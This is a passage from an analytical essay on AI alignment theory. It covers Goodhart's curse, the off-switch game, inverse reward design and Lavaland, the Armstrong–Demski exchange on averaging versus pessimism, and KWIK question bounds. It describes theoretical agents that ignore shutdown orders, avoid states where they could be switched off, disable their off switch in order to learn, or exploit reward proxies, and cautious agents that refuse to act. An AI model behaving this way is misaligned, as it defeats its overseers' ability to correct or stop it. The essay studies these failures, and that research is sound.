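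| Rob's belief about the value | Book at once | Ask first | Misheard answers Rob can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | none |

As Rob becomes more confident, he gains less from asking, and a lower error rate in the answers is enough to make asking a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences will defer only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where a robot dealing with a person who isn't fully rational will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

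This part of Yudkowsky's argument is therefore well supported. An agent that is certain about $T$ has no reason to treat "stop!" as evidence about $T$. It might still have a reason to listen, because people can know facts that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows someone's utility function exactly could still choose an action that the person knows would be disastrous. "Stop!" might mean that there is a child behind the truck. But this reason also weakens as the agent's knowledge of the world surpasses that of the people around it.

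Ignoring the shouting is harmful because of the error in $T$. If $T$ and $V$ were the same, it would be harmless, or even right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) isolates this kind of error in a small game. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky option at $2 + 52\theta$. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so this robot takes the risky option whatever the person tells it. When $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, which is enough to make the person's average payoff negative.

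The faulty robot's two hypotheses disagree about the risky option by 52 points. If the robot had to query every ambiguous input, it would ask about this one, but no answer could change its choice. Carey also let the person order a shutdown, and the faulty robot ignored the order because it expected more from continuing. Hard-coding the robot to obey raised the value of the game to 0.9, until Carey gave the robot a way to avoid the states in which the person could shut it down.

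The agent may also stop deferring before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Suppose Rob believes that the hotel's value to Alice is between −40 and 60, and he mishears 10% of answers. Asking her is worth 15.4 to him, while a free and accurate scan of her brain is worth 18. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the agent can get information as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

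*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this further by describing an agent that works out where its learning rule will eventually lead and then ignores the "frantically waving humans" who say they made a mistake in the rule. The supplement reports that several workshops, with mathematicians including an olympiad gold medalist, failed to produce a design that avoids this. It adds that the world has put very little effort into the problem, so the workshops' failure is weak evidence that no such design exists.

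Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a solution that critically depends on a system's ignorance of some discoverable fact "should be considered unsatisfactory in the long term". The safeguard in the brain-scan case fails this requirement because the agent behaves well only while it doesn't know what brains contain. The requirement is a standard for designers and doesn't predict whether a given safeguard will fail. It also doesn't rule out every form of uncertainty. If learning brings the agent closer to $V$, the agent needs the protection of uncertainty less as its uncertainty shrinks. The requirement matters most when designers want uncertainty to protect people from a badly chosen $T$, and the brain-scan case is evidence against using uncertainty that way.

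### Too little uncertainty or too much

Designers could respond by making the agent more uncertain, but Yudkowsky argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the agent's uncertainty is narrow enough for it to act, it will be confident about some bad plans, and optimization will select those. If its uncertainty is broad enough to cover every possible error, it may never act or may have to ask about every plan.

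One way to keep an agent uncertain is to give it a target $T$ that even a superintelligence couldn't determine. But if nothing the agent could observe would determine $T$, then human behaviour can't be strong evidence about $T$ either, and the agent is again insensitive to "stop!". This argument is convincing if no evidence can reduce the uncertainty. It is less convincing if the agent can always learn a little more about $T$ from people's behaviour without ever determining it, because the agent would then keep some reason to listen, though possibly a very small one.

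The other way is to include so many hypotheses that something close to $V$ must be among them, and to make the agent averse to any plan that scores badly under one of them. This can make the agent too cautious to act. Suppose the features the coffee robot understands make a path worth 5 points more than standing still. The path also changes a hundred other things by 0.1 each, and the robot has no examples showing how much people care about them. If each of their weights could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the worst case subtracts 10 points and the robot stays where it is. The same will happen with almost any path that affects much of the world.

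The robot could ask about the path, but the next path will change the hundred things in different proportions, so it will have to ask again. In this linear model, it can eventually stop asking, because a hundred exact ratings of suitably different paths determine all hundred weights. So even with very broad uncertainty, the robot doesn't have to keep asking about every new plan if the answers generalize, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that they won't.

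Caution can also make an agent less willing to ask. The result that information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update correctly. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because they also give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Designers who make an agent more cautious could therefore weaken its reason to consult people, and would have to build in a separate reason to ask.

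Arbital also warns that an agent that refuses to act or asks all the time is a nuisance, so its programmers might turn off the caution in cases that seem safe. The agent would then find the flaws in their definition of "safe-seeming" as it optimized. This is a plausible prediction about how people will behave, but it isn't a consequence of the mathematics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found both sides of the dilemma in their model, noting that people will find it hard to correct an overconfident robot and that an underconfident one will be ineffective. When they made the robot more uncertain than its evidence justified, it became more willing to wait for the person but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

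Yudkowsky would answer that this robot has the right target. Its uncertainty is correct with respect to $T$, and in the model $T$ and $V$ are the same. For the middle course to work in practice, the agent's hypotheses must include something close enough to $V$ (an assumption called realizability), and the evidence must lead the agent towards it. The second condition could fail even if the first holds. The heroin agent may well have considered the hypothesis that people value their long-term health and rejected it because the designers' definition tied value to something else.

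In the dilemma, Yudkowsky also requires more coverage than a designer may need, because the uncertainty must never underestimate the gap between $U$ and $V$. A designer could aim to catch only the errors that are both severe and likely to rank near the top, while leaving some useful plans that every hypothesis approves of. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, or how to do it for human values, so the claim that there is no workable middle is a conjecture.

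### The missing conditions

Arbital says the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". It gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, in which the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. Picking the highest proxy score is then the best available strategy, and it will probably lead to a very high true value.

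Suppose true values and errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent picks the highest-scoring of a million plans. The winning score is about 6.9, on average half true value and half error. The error is large and upward, as the curse predicts. But a true value of 3.4 is better than 99.9% of the plans, and the best plan's true value is only about 4.9. Selecting for error is therefore different from selecting for bad outcomes, and the argument needs a further condition to link the two.

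*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives one such condition, which depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. When extreme errors are this rare, a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. If such light-tailed errors are also independent of the true value, the true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger. When errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true values, a very high score usually comes from an enormous error. The expected true value may rise at first, but in the limit it falls back to the average for plans picked at random.

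*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to language models tuned with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, developers can get as much true value as they like by relaxing the penalty, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty doesn't prevent the failure.

Even the heavy-tailed case is milder than the heroin story, since a plan that is no better than random is usually just useless. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that if the errors are independent of the true value, selection can't do worse than random on average. If the errors depend on the true value, it can, even with an unbiased evaluator. For example, suppose that true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy is exact except for plans worth between −3 and −2, where it has an unbiased normal error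 with standard deviation 2. Keeping the top 1% of plans by proxy score gives an average true value of about 2.6. Keeping the top 1 in 300,000 gives about −1.6, because roughly nine in ten of those plans are worth between −3 and −2.

A reviewer of the same post thought independence implausible because of what amounts to the extremal effect. In one of the reviewer's examples, smiling faces indicate happy people until most of the faces in the world are imitations. In the other, an expert can judge an ordinary research proposal but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, but through extrapolation more than random error.

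Arbital suggests that the condition involves an asymmetry, which it illustrates with smiles. A world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than today's, so it scores fairly well if the proxy is the number of smiles. But it might contain only about $10^{-30}$ of the smiles that an agent could produce by making tiny molecular smiley faces, which have almost no value. The world people want is therefore a small peak in the proxy, far below the highest one. If this is typical of human values, an agent that searches widely enough will almost always pass over what people want. Arbital offers the idea as a "handwave", and how often a learned target has this shape is an empirical question.

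## The view that an agent which keeps track of its uncertainty will avoid the problem

Yudkowsky's argument requires the agent to be confident about plans that people would hate. Some researchers think designers can prevent that confidence. Designers have usually thought about only a few situations when they write down a reward, and an agent that takes this into account should be unsure how the reward applies in others. It can then avoid plans whose value is unclear, or ask about them.

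### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that produces this behaviour on maps of grass and dirt. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, interpreted in light of the maps she had in mind.

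Alice's reward can be incomplete even if she knows all about lava. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this specification uncertainty. The paper assumes that people could write down their preferences exactly if they had enough time, but until they do, they don't know which program would express those preferences.

The robot's inference assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour on the training maps. Let $w$ be the true weights and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ on the training maps will cover a certain average amount of dirt, grass and so on, written $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is then

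$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(w')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the rewards she could have written and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot combines this with its prior by Bayes' rule.

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. One leads the robot across four squares of grass, and the other leads it around the grass, which loses 2 points for the extra time. If the robot really loses 1 point for each square of grass it crosses and $\beta$ is 1, she writes the second reward 88% of the time. If it loses nothing for crossing grass, she writes it 12% of the time. When the robot sees the second reward, its odds that grass matters therefore rise by a factor of about seven. But the training maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula,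 and the robot's uncertainty about lava stays as wide as it was in the prior.

The sum in the formula takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of rewards. In the other, the robot learns as if Alice had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces.

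To choose a path, the robot draws a set of weights from its posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case score across the set. This is pessimism, which means scoring a plan by the worst value that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If lava is terrible under some of the sampled weights, the robot goes around it.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot using their method entered lava, compared with one that took the stated reward literally.

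In the simplest condition, the robot could detect each terrain type directly, including lava. A second condition modelled reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could end up in the lava, but a robot that had inferred its uncertainty allowed for Alice having meant either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

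The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no lava detector. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give the target 1 point, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one condition she fitted a linear rule to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and in the other she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target.

The inference method reduced lava entries in the two simple conditions, and the results with the linear rule were essentially the same. All the robots did much worse with the classifier, because it had to give lava one of three familiar labels and sometimes labeled it "target". These results support the idea that a robot can be uncertain about a danger nobody named, provided its inputs still show that something is unfamiliar.

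The experiments are an easy test of the method, since the maps are small and the robot can usually go around the lava. The rewards are also linear, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain as colour values, probably no linear rule would match the true reward. They add that a pessimistic robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this.

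### A forbidden object as one example of what matters

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applied similar reasoning to the rules that designers add after something goes wrong. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing points for every turn it takes, and runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a penalty for running over babies, and the robot runs over vases instead. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed.

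The robot might estimate from other labelled examples that people value one in six types of object, each about a tenth as much as a baby. If a baby is worth 100 points and the robot loses 1 point per turn, crushing an unfamiliar object has an expected loss of 10/6, or about 1.7 points. The robot will therefore take a detour of one turn to avoid the object, but not two.

The robot can also learn that people are overconfident. Suppose they first say that one in twelve objects matters, then raise this to one in nine and later one in six, each time because they judge in hindsight that the robot has crushed too much. The robot could infer from these corrections that the real share is closer to one in three. The expected loss from crushing an object then rises to 3.3 points, so the robot will take a three-turn detour.

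This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that designers will make the uncertainty too narrow, because the robot can learn how wide it should be. However, it can learn this only for quantities in its model, such as the share of objects that matter. Armstrong acknowledged that some human uncertainty might not fit into the AI's model. For example, before people had the idea that human values are complex and fragile, nobody would have thought to estimate how complex they are.

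### Three ways to score an uncertain plan

Armstrong's robot averages over its hypotheses, while the Lavaland robot uses the worst case. A third option is to take the average and subtract $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the scores. In the smiles example, hypothesis A counts smiles, hypothesis B counts wellbeing, and each has a probability of one half.

| Plan (smiles, wellbeing) | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.2 s.d. | Mean − 2 s.d. |
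|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (20, 0) | 10 | 0 | 8 | −10 |
| Plan chosen | (20, 0) | (6, 6) | (20, 0) | (6, 6) |

The standard deviation for (20, 0) is 10, so its penalized score is $10 - 10\lambda$, which falls below 6 when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. Ranking options by their mean applies no penalty. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that maximizes expected reward acts as if it were certain of the average reward, so it makes no use of its uncertainty.

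The two cautious rules can also pick different plans. Suppose we add the plan (20, 7), which is better than (6, 6) under both hypotheses. The worst-case rule picks it. Its mean is 13.5 and its standard deviation is 6.5, so an agent with $\lambda = 2$ scores it at 0.5 and picks (6, 6). A large penalty can therefore make an agent reject a plan that is better whatever people turn out to want. The worst-case rule avoids this flaw but ignores probabilities, so it would reject (20, 0) even if the agent were 99.9% sure that people care only about smiles.

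Both cautious rules also depend on where we set each hypothesis's zero. Suppose we score every plan by its difference from (20, 0). That plan then scores 0 under both hypotheses, while (6, 6) scores −14 under A and 6 under B. The gaps between plans under each hypothesis don't change, but the worst-case rule now picks (20, 0), and so does the penalty for any value of $\lambda$. The worst-case rule picks the zero-point plan unless some other plan is better under every hypothesis.

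Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points in Lavaland: the robot's starting state, the average features of its path in training, and an adjustment for the total reward available on the map. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to a baseline, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. This can differ a lot from the value of the starting state. A robot that does nothing in a burning house looks harmless compared with the baseline, but terrible compared with the house at the start.

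Designers also have to decide whether to take the worst case over a whole path or at each step. Suppose a plan produces 5 smiles in its first step and 5 units of wellbeing in its second. Its worst case is 5 overall, but each step is worth 0 under one of the hypotheses, so the step-by-step score is 0. The step-by-step version was much more reliable in Lavaland, even though it seems too cautious in this example, where the plan isn't worth 0 under any single hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the robot had only a limited sample of weights. The whole-path version works well only if one sampled set contains the worst case for every terrain at once. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies caution step by step, treating the unknown parameters as independent from one step to the next.

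### How much caution costs

Recent experiments suggest that accurate uncertainty estimates can matter more than the choice of decision rule. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained agents in 100 random grid worlds. Each agent saw five short demonstrations, which covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. Results were scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best possible behaviour scored 100. With an accurate but slow method for computing the posterior, maximizing the mean scored 75.4 and maximizing the average over the worst tenth of hypotheses scored 75.8, so the more cautious rule did not lower the score.

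An earlier approximate method produced much worse beliefs. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Maximizing the mean with this method earned −22, which is worse than moving at random. The cautious rule raised this to 37, a large gain but only about 60% of what accurate beliefs would have added.

They also found that the best policy looks bad to a cautious agent. The best policy passes through squares that the demonstrations didn't cover, so it averaged −4 over the worst tenth of hypotheses, compared with 62 for the cautious policy. An agent can therefore be correctly uncertain and still reject the best plan, unless someone gives it more information.

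In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested a robot that planned cautiously and asked a person questions to learn the reward. In 12-by-12 grids, the robot either planned for the worst case over 10 or 100 sampled rewards, or subtracted the variance of the scores multiplied by 1 or 100. The smaller variance penalty gave the best balance. Before the robot had learned the reward, the cautious planners sometimes stayed near the start and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". This problem disappeared once the answers had established the reward, which took six questions in the basic set-up, each answered separately for five grids. However, the answers came from a simulated person who worked them out from the true reward.

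### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, who has worked on the theory of agents at MIRI, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. His first objection is that if a slightly wrong reward is unsafe to optimize hard, a weighted average of slightly wrong rewards should be unsafe too, because the average is also a slightly wrong reward. Averaging might let an agent search harder before something goes wrong, but Demski saw no reason why it would remove the limit on how hard the agent can safely search.

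A result from the second section supports this. Marklund and colleagues showed that a safe proxy may have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward. Their proof covers a proxy that equals the average true reward given everything the designer has communicated, so averaging correctly doesn't remove this requirement. However, the result relies on the doubtful assumption that values generalize badly.

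Suppose an agent has ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 10%, and one of them is true. A plan scores 10 under the nine wrong hypotheses and −50 under the true one, so its average score is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. A safer plan scores 3 under all ten. An agent that maximizes the average score picks the first plan, and the actual result for people is −50. The agent included the true hypothesis and gave it the correct weight, but the other nine outweighed it.

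In this case the true hypothesis would need a probability of about 12% to change the choice. Demski points out that its probability has to be above one half to guarantee that the agent gives it any consideration. Suppose every hypothesis scores plans between 0 and 1, and the true one has probability $p$. Reducing the true score from 1 to 0 lowers the average by $p$, while raising all the others from 0 to 1 increases it by $1-p$. If $p$ is below one half, the agent will make that trade whenever it is available. Demski adds that the real situation should be better, because plausible hypotheses will overlap with the truth, since they all had to fit the same data.

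In this example, the worst-case rule picks the safer plan, as does any penalty with $\lambda$ above 0.06. But suppose the true hypothesis isn't on the list, and the first plan scores 10 under all ten hypotheses that are. Then the mean and the worst case are both 10, the standard deviation is zero, and all three rules pick the bad plan. This is Demski's realizability objection, and it applies to pessimism as much as to averaging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which reduces an action's score when value estimates or human ratings vary, states the assumption this approach requires, which is that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. Yudkowsky argues that a wide search will find cases where this assumption is false.

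A commenter on Demski's post suggested a weaker requirement, that every plan the true values rule out is also ruled out by at least one hypothesis on the list, even if the true values aren't on it. This seems much easier to meet, since a crude hypothesis such as "never cause mass death" could rule out many disasters without describing what people want. But it protects people only if the agent rejects every plan that any hypothesis rules out, and an agent that maximizes the mean doesn't do that.

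Demski's last main objection is about calibration, which means that an agent's estimates match what it observes on average. Bayesian averaging removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is correct, as the second section described. Demski replies that priors usually aren't correct, and that Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee the agent will notice. If plans that a calibrated learner scored above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it would start to score such plans lower. But this requires a record of similar plans, and an agent has no such record for extreme plans that nobody has tried.

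### Armstrong's reply from diminishing returns

Armstrong replied that Demski's one-half threshold assumes value is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when something they care about disappears, the true hypothesis will give very low scores to plans that eliminate it, and even a small probability on that hypothesis will be enough to protect it.

In the smiles example, suppose the agent must choose between (6, 6) and a plan with $x$ smiles and no wellbeing. With the original linear scores, it picks the smiles when $x$ is above 12. If each hypothesis takes the square root of its quantity instead, the threshold rises to 24. The agent now prefers (6, 6) to (20, 0) without any special caution, but a more capable agent that can make 25 smiles will still choose the plan with no wellbeing.

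Logarithms give more protection, because the score then falls without limit as wellbeing approaches zero, so no number of smiles can make up for losing all of it. But 37,000 smiles with 0.001 units of wellbeing would still score higher than (6, 6). Diminishing returns therefore protect people only if the penalty for losses steepens faster than the agent finds ways to increase the other quantities.

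Armstrong had already considered steeper losses in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. In that model, people care about five known quantities and 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, and each quantity equals the square root of what the agent invests in it. If the agent considers only the five known quantities, it raises each to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105, it raises the known ones to about 8 and the others to about 0.8. But it invests almost nothing in quantities that are especially hard to raise, even though people probably care about some of them.

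Armstrong then assumed that people's lives are only as good as the lowest of the 105 quantities they care about. When only a few quantities take a lot of resources to raise, the agent still neglects them on the chance that people don't care about them. When 40 are hard to raise, the chance that people care about none of them is about 1.4%, and the agent raises all 1,005 to the same level. Maximizing ordinary expected value leads it to do this because it believes that human values require balance.

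The same change works in the smiles example. Suppose hypothesis C scores a plan by whichever is lower, smiles or wellbeing. If C has probability $c$ and the agent splits the rest equally between A and B, then (20, 0) has a mean of $10(1-c)$ and (6, 6) still has a mean of 6. The agent switches to (6, 6) when $c$ exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as for the penalty $\lambda$.

Armstrong generalized this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Anyone with a good reason to use the worst case can add that reason to the hypotheses and average as usual, which also lets the agent weigh the danger against other things. Suppose one of a trillion trillion variables is essential to people, and nobody knows which. The worst-case rule treats them all as essential, so if one is already at a disastrous level, the agent will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of fixing it.

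This argument is convincing when designers can state their reason for caution, but less so when the reason is that they may have forgotten something, because they can't write a hypothesis about a variable they haven't thought of. Armstrong allows that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, so a crude minimum could be safer in practice. A commenter gave another exception, in which an opponent has hidden landmines where a driver is most likely to hit one, so averaging over random positions underestimates the danger.

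In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get cautious behaviour from averaging in a different way. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a very bad reward of $-L$. Suppose $L$ is 100, the agent expects 0.9 from carrying on as usual, and an untried scheme could earn 1. The agent will reject the scheme if it sees more than about a 0.1% chance of getting −100 instead. When its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

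Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own optimization never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor does. The agent doesn't need to know which new kinds of event are bad, but it also waits for a mentor to cause the beneficial ones first. The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true environment.

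### What each side conceded

Armstrong fully agreed that the approach needs realizability. His plan was to define human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so that the agent's hypotheses include the correct answer by definition. This guarantees that the agent can represent its target $T$, but people are safe only if the procedure's output is close to their values $V$. He also accepted that Goodhart effects remain if designers leave out a key variable or treat something essential as an ordinary good that the agent can trade away. Getting the numbers somewhat wrong matters much less, because that only rescales parts of the score.

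Demski agreed that adding information about human values can reduce Goodhart effects, though he wasn't sure it could remove them. He complained that nobody had made a clear case that maximizing expected value is safe under strong optimization, but he said he wasn't claiming that it is wrong.

By the end of the exchange, Demski and the commenter who proposed the veto condition disagreed mainly about which plans an agent would choose under hard optimization. The commenter expected it to prefer familiar plans, because all its hypotheses approve of those, and to ask before trying anything strange. Demski answered that there are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, so some unfamiliar plans will probably have a higher average score despite scoring terribly under one or two hypotheses.

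Asking would help in the ten-hypothesis case. If a person could tell the agent whether the true hypothesis is the one that scores the plan at −50, the agent would take the risky plan 90% of the time and the safer one otherwise, for an average of 9.3 instead of 4. It should therefore ask if doing so lowers its score by less than 5.3 points. Demski was concerned about what happens later, when no available evidence can distinguish the remaining hypotheses, or when asking more questions would lower the score by more than the answers would raise it. The agent will then optimize the average of the remaining hypotheses. Marklund and colleagues also leave open the possibility that asking helps. Their bound applies to a reward that designers fix in advance, and they suggest that an agent could do better by continuing to ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

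## The view that questions can become rare

An agent that can ask people about its plans will avoid many of Demski's bad cases, but people have limited time to answer. Learning theorists have proved upper bounds on how many questions a learner needs. Some of these bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that an optimizer picks.

### Learners that never guess

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define a strict learning framework of the same name, abbreviated KWIK. The environment picks the true rule from a class of hypotheses $H$ that is known to the learner, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output. The run fails if any prediction is off by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The learner must keep the probability of failure below some small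 $\delta$ and the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit.

Li and colleagues allowed the environment to supply the least helpful inputs possible, because an agent's behaviour often affects what it sees next, as with the disguised tanks. A limit that holds for every sequence of inputs also holds when an agent searches for plans and asks about the ones it ranks highest.

If the hypothesis class $H$ is finite and the answers are exact, the learner can ask only when the hypotheses that fit the data disagree, as the learner in the MIRI talk does. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most $|H|-1$ questions before only one remains.

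Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With 20 patrons, more than a million different groups could turn up. But there are only $20 \times 19 = 380$ possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

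Similarly, an agent that has 1,000 hypotheses about what people want and asks whenever its top-ranked plan is ambiguous will ask at most 999 questions in its lifetime, however many plans it searches. Yudkowsky could be right that each of its first 999 choices will be ambiguous, but none after that would be.

An optimizer can use up this whole allowance. Suppose all 1,000 hypotheses give a sensible plan 6 points. Each also gives 10,000 points to its own odd plan and none to the other hypotheses' odd plans. Every odd plan then averages 10 points, so the agent proposes one after another, and each "no" eliminates only one hypothesis. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that the limit of $|H|-1$ is exact for yes-or-no rules whenever every group of remaining hypotheses has an input on which just one of them differs from the rest.

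Some infinite classes need even fewer questions. If the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ features and the answers are exact, $d$ questions are enough. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent looks for the lowest-cost of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of its three features, with unknown weights. The agent takes the middle route and learns that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtracting, it can work out that (0, 1, 1) costs 2. It can also tell that it doesn't have enough information to work out the cost of (0, 0, 1).

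In general, the learner asks only when the new input isn't a combination of inputs it has already asked about, which can happen at most $d$ times in $d$ dimensions. An agent that guessed weights of (1, 1, 1) would fit the same data. It would estimate the costs of the top, middle and bottom routes as 14, 13 and 14, and would take the middle route forever, although the true cost of the top route is 12.

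Noisy answers raise these numbers a lot. Suppose people approve of a plan some fraction of the time, and the agent must estimate that fraction to within 5 percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) with 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). For this single plan, the limit in Li and colleagues' paper is $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$, or about 1,060 answers. For weighted sums, the limit rises from $d$ to roughly $d^3/\varepsilon^4$.

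### One positive input among many

Other simple classes require a very large number of questions. Sayedi and colleagues consider rules under which exactly one string of $n$ bits is positive. A learner that has seen only negative strings can't rule out that the next new one is positive, so nearly every new input is ambiguous, even though any two hypotheses disagree about just two strings. In the worst case, the learner has to ask $2^n - 1$ questions, which is more than a billion for 30-bit strings.

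A learner that may make one mistake needs no questions at all for this class, because it can predict "negative" until it turns out to be wrong. Sayedi and colleagues extended this to any finite class by letting the learner follow the majority of its hypotheses when the minority is small. If the majority is wrong, few hypotheses remain, so the learner has paid for the mistake with a lot of progress. With $k$ mistakes allowed, it needs at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ questions. For a million hypotheses, this gives:

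| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

Questions can become rare very quickly if people can tolerate a few mistakes. But if the one positive string stands for a catastrophic plan, a single mistake is enough to cause the catastrophe.

An agent could also decide that a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is too small to justify asking a question. This is reasonable if its choice of plan is unrelated to which plan is catastrophic. But if the catastrophic plan gets an unusually high score, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the proxy, the agent may pick it first, and the plan it picks is then much more likely to be catastrophic than one in a billion.

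It also matters which kind of mistake a learner makes. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it meets every condition on some unknown list, drawn from 40 possible conditions. Li and colleagues note that a learner which answers "no" when uncertain will make at most 41 mistakes on such rules, while a KWIK learner may need to ask on the order of $2^{20}$ questions, about a million. The first learner's mistakes are all rejections of acceptable plans, which are usually harmless. However, it learns from them only if someone tells it that a rejected plan was acceptable, and people may not look at rejected plans.

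### When the true rule isn't in the class

KWIK learning assumes realizability. If this assumption is false, the agent's predictions may be wrong, but Li and colleagues still require the limit on questions to hold. The agent will therefore stop asking questions within that limit even if it has learned the wrong thing.

Take the agent that is unsure whether people value smiles or wellbeing, and suppose that people actually value wellbeing and freedom. It asks about the plan with 20 smiles and no wellbeing, and the answer eliminates the smiles hypothesis. With only the wellbeing hypothesis left, there is no disagreement to prompt another question, so the agent never asks again, even about a plan that makes everyone well by taking away their freedom. If it did ask, the answer would contradict its last hypothesis, and it would learn that all its hypotheses were wrong.

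Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case open. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a version in which even the best hypothesis may have some error, and found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. This is a serious limitation for an agent that learns values, because nobody expects its list of hypotheses to include an exact description of those values.

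### A pessimistic agent that asks less and less

A very broad list makes realizability more plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent whose list could include every model of the world that a computer can run. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over those models.

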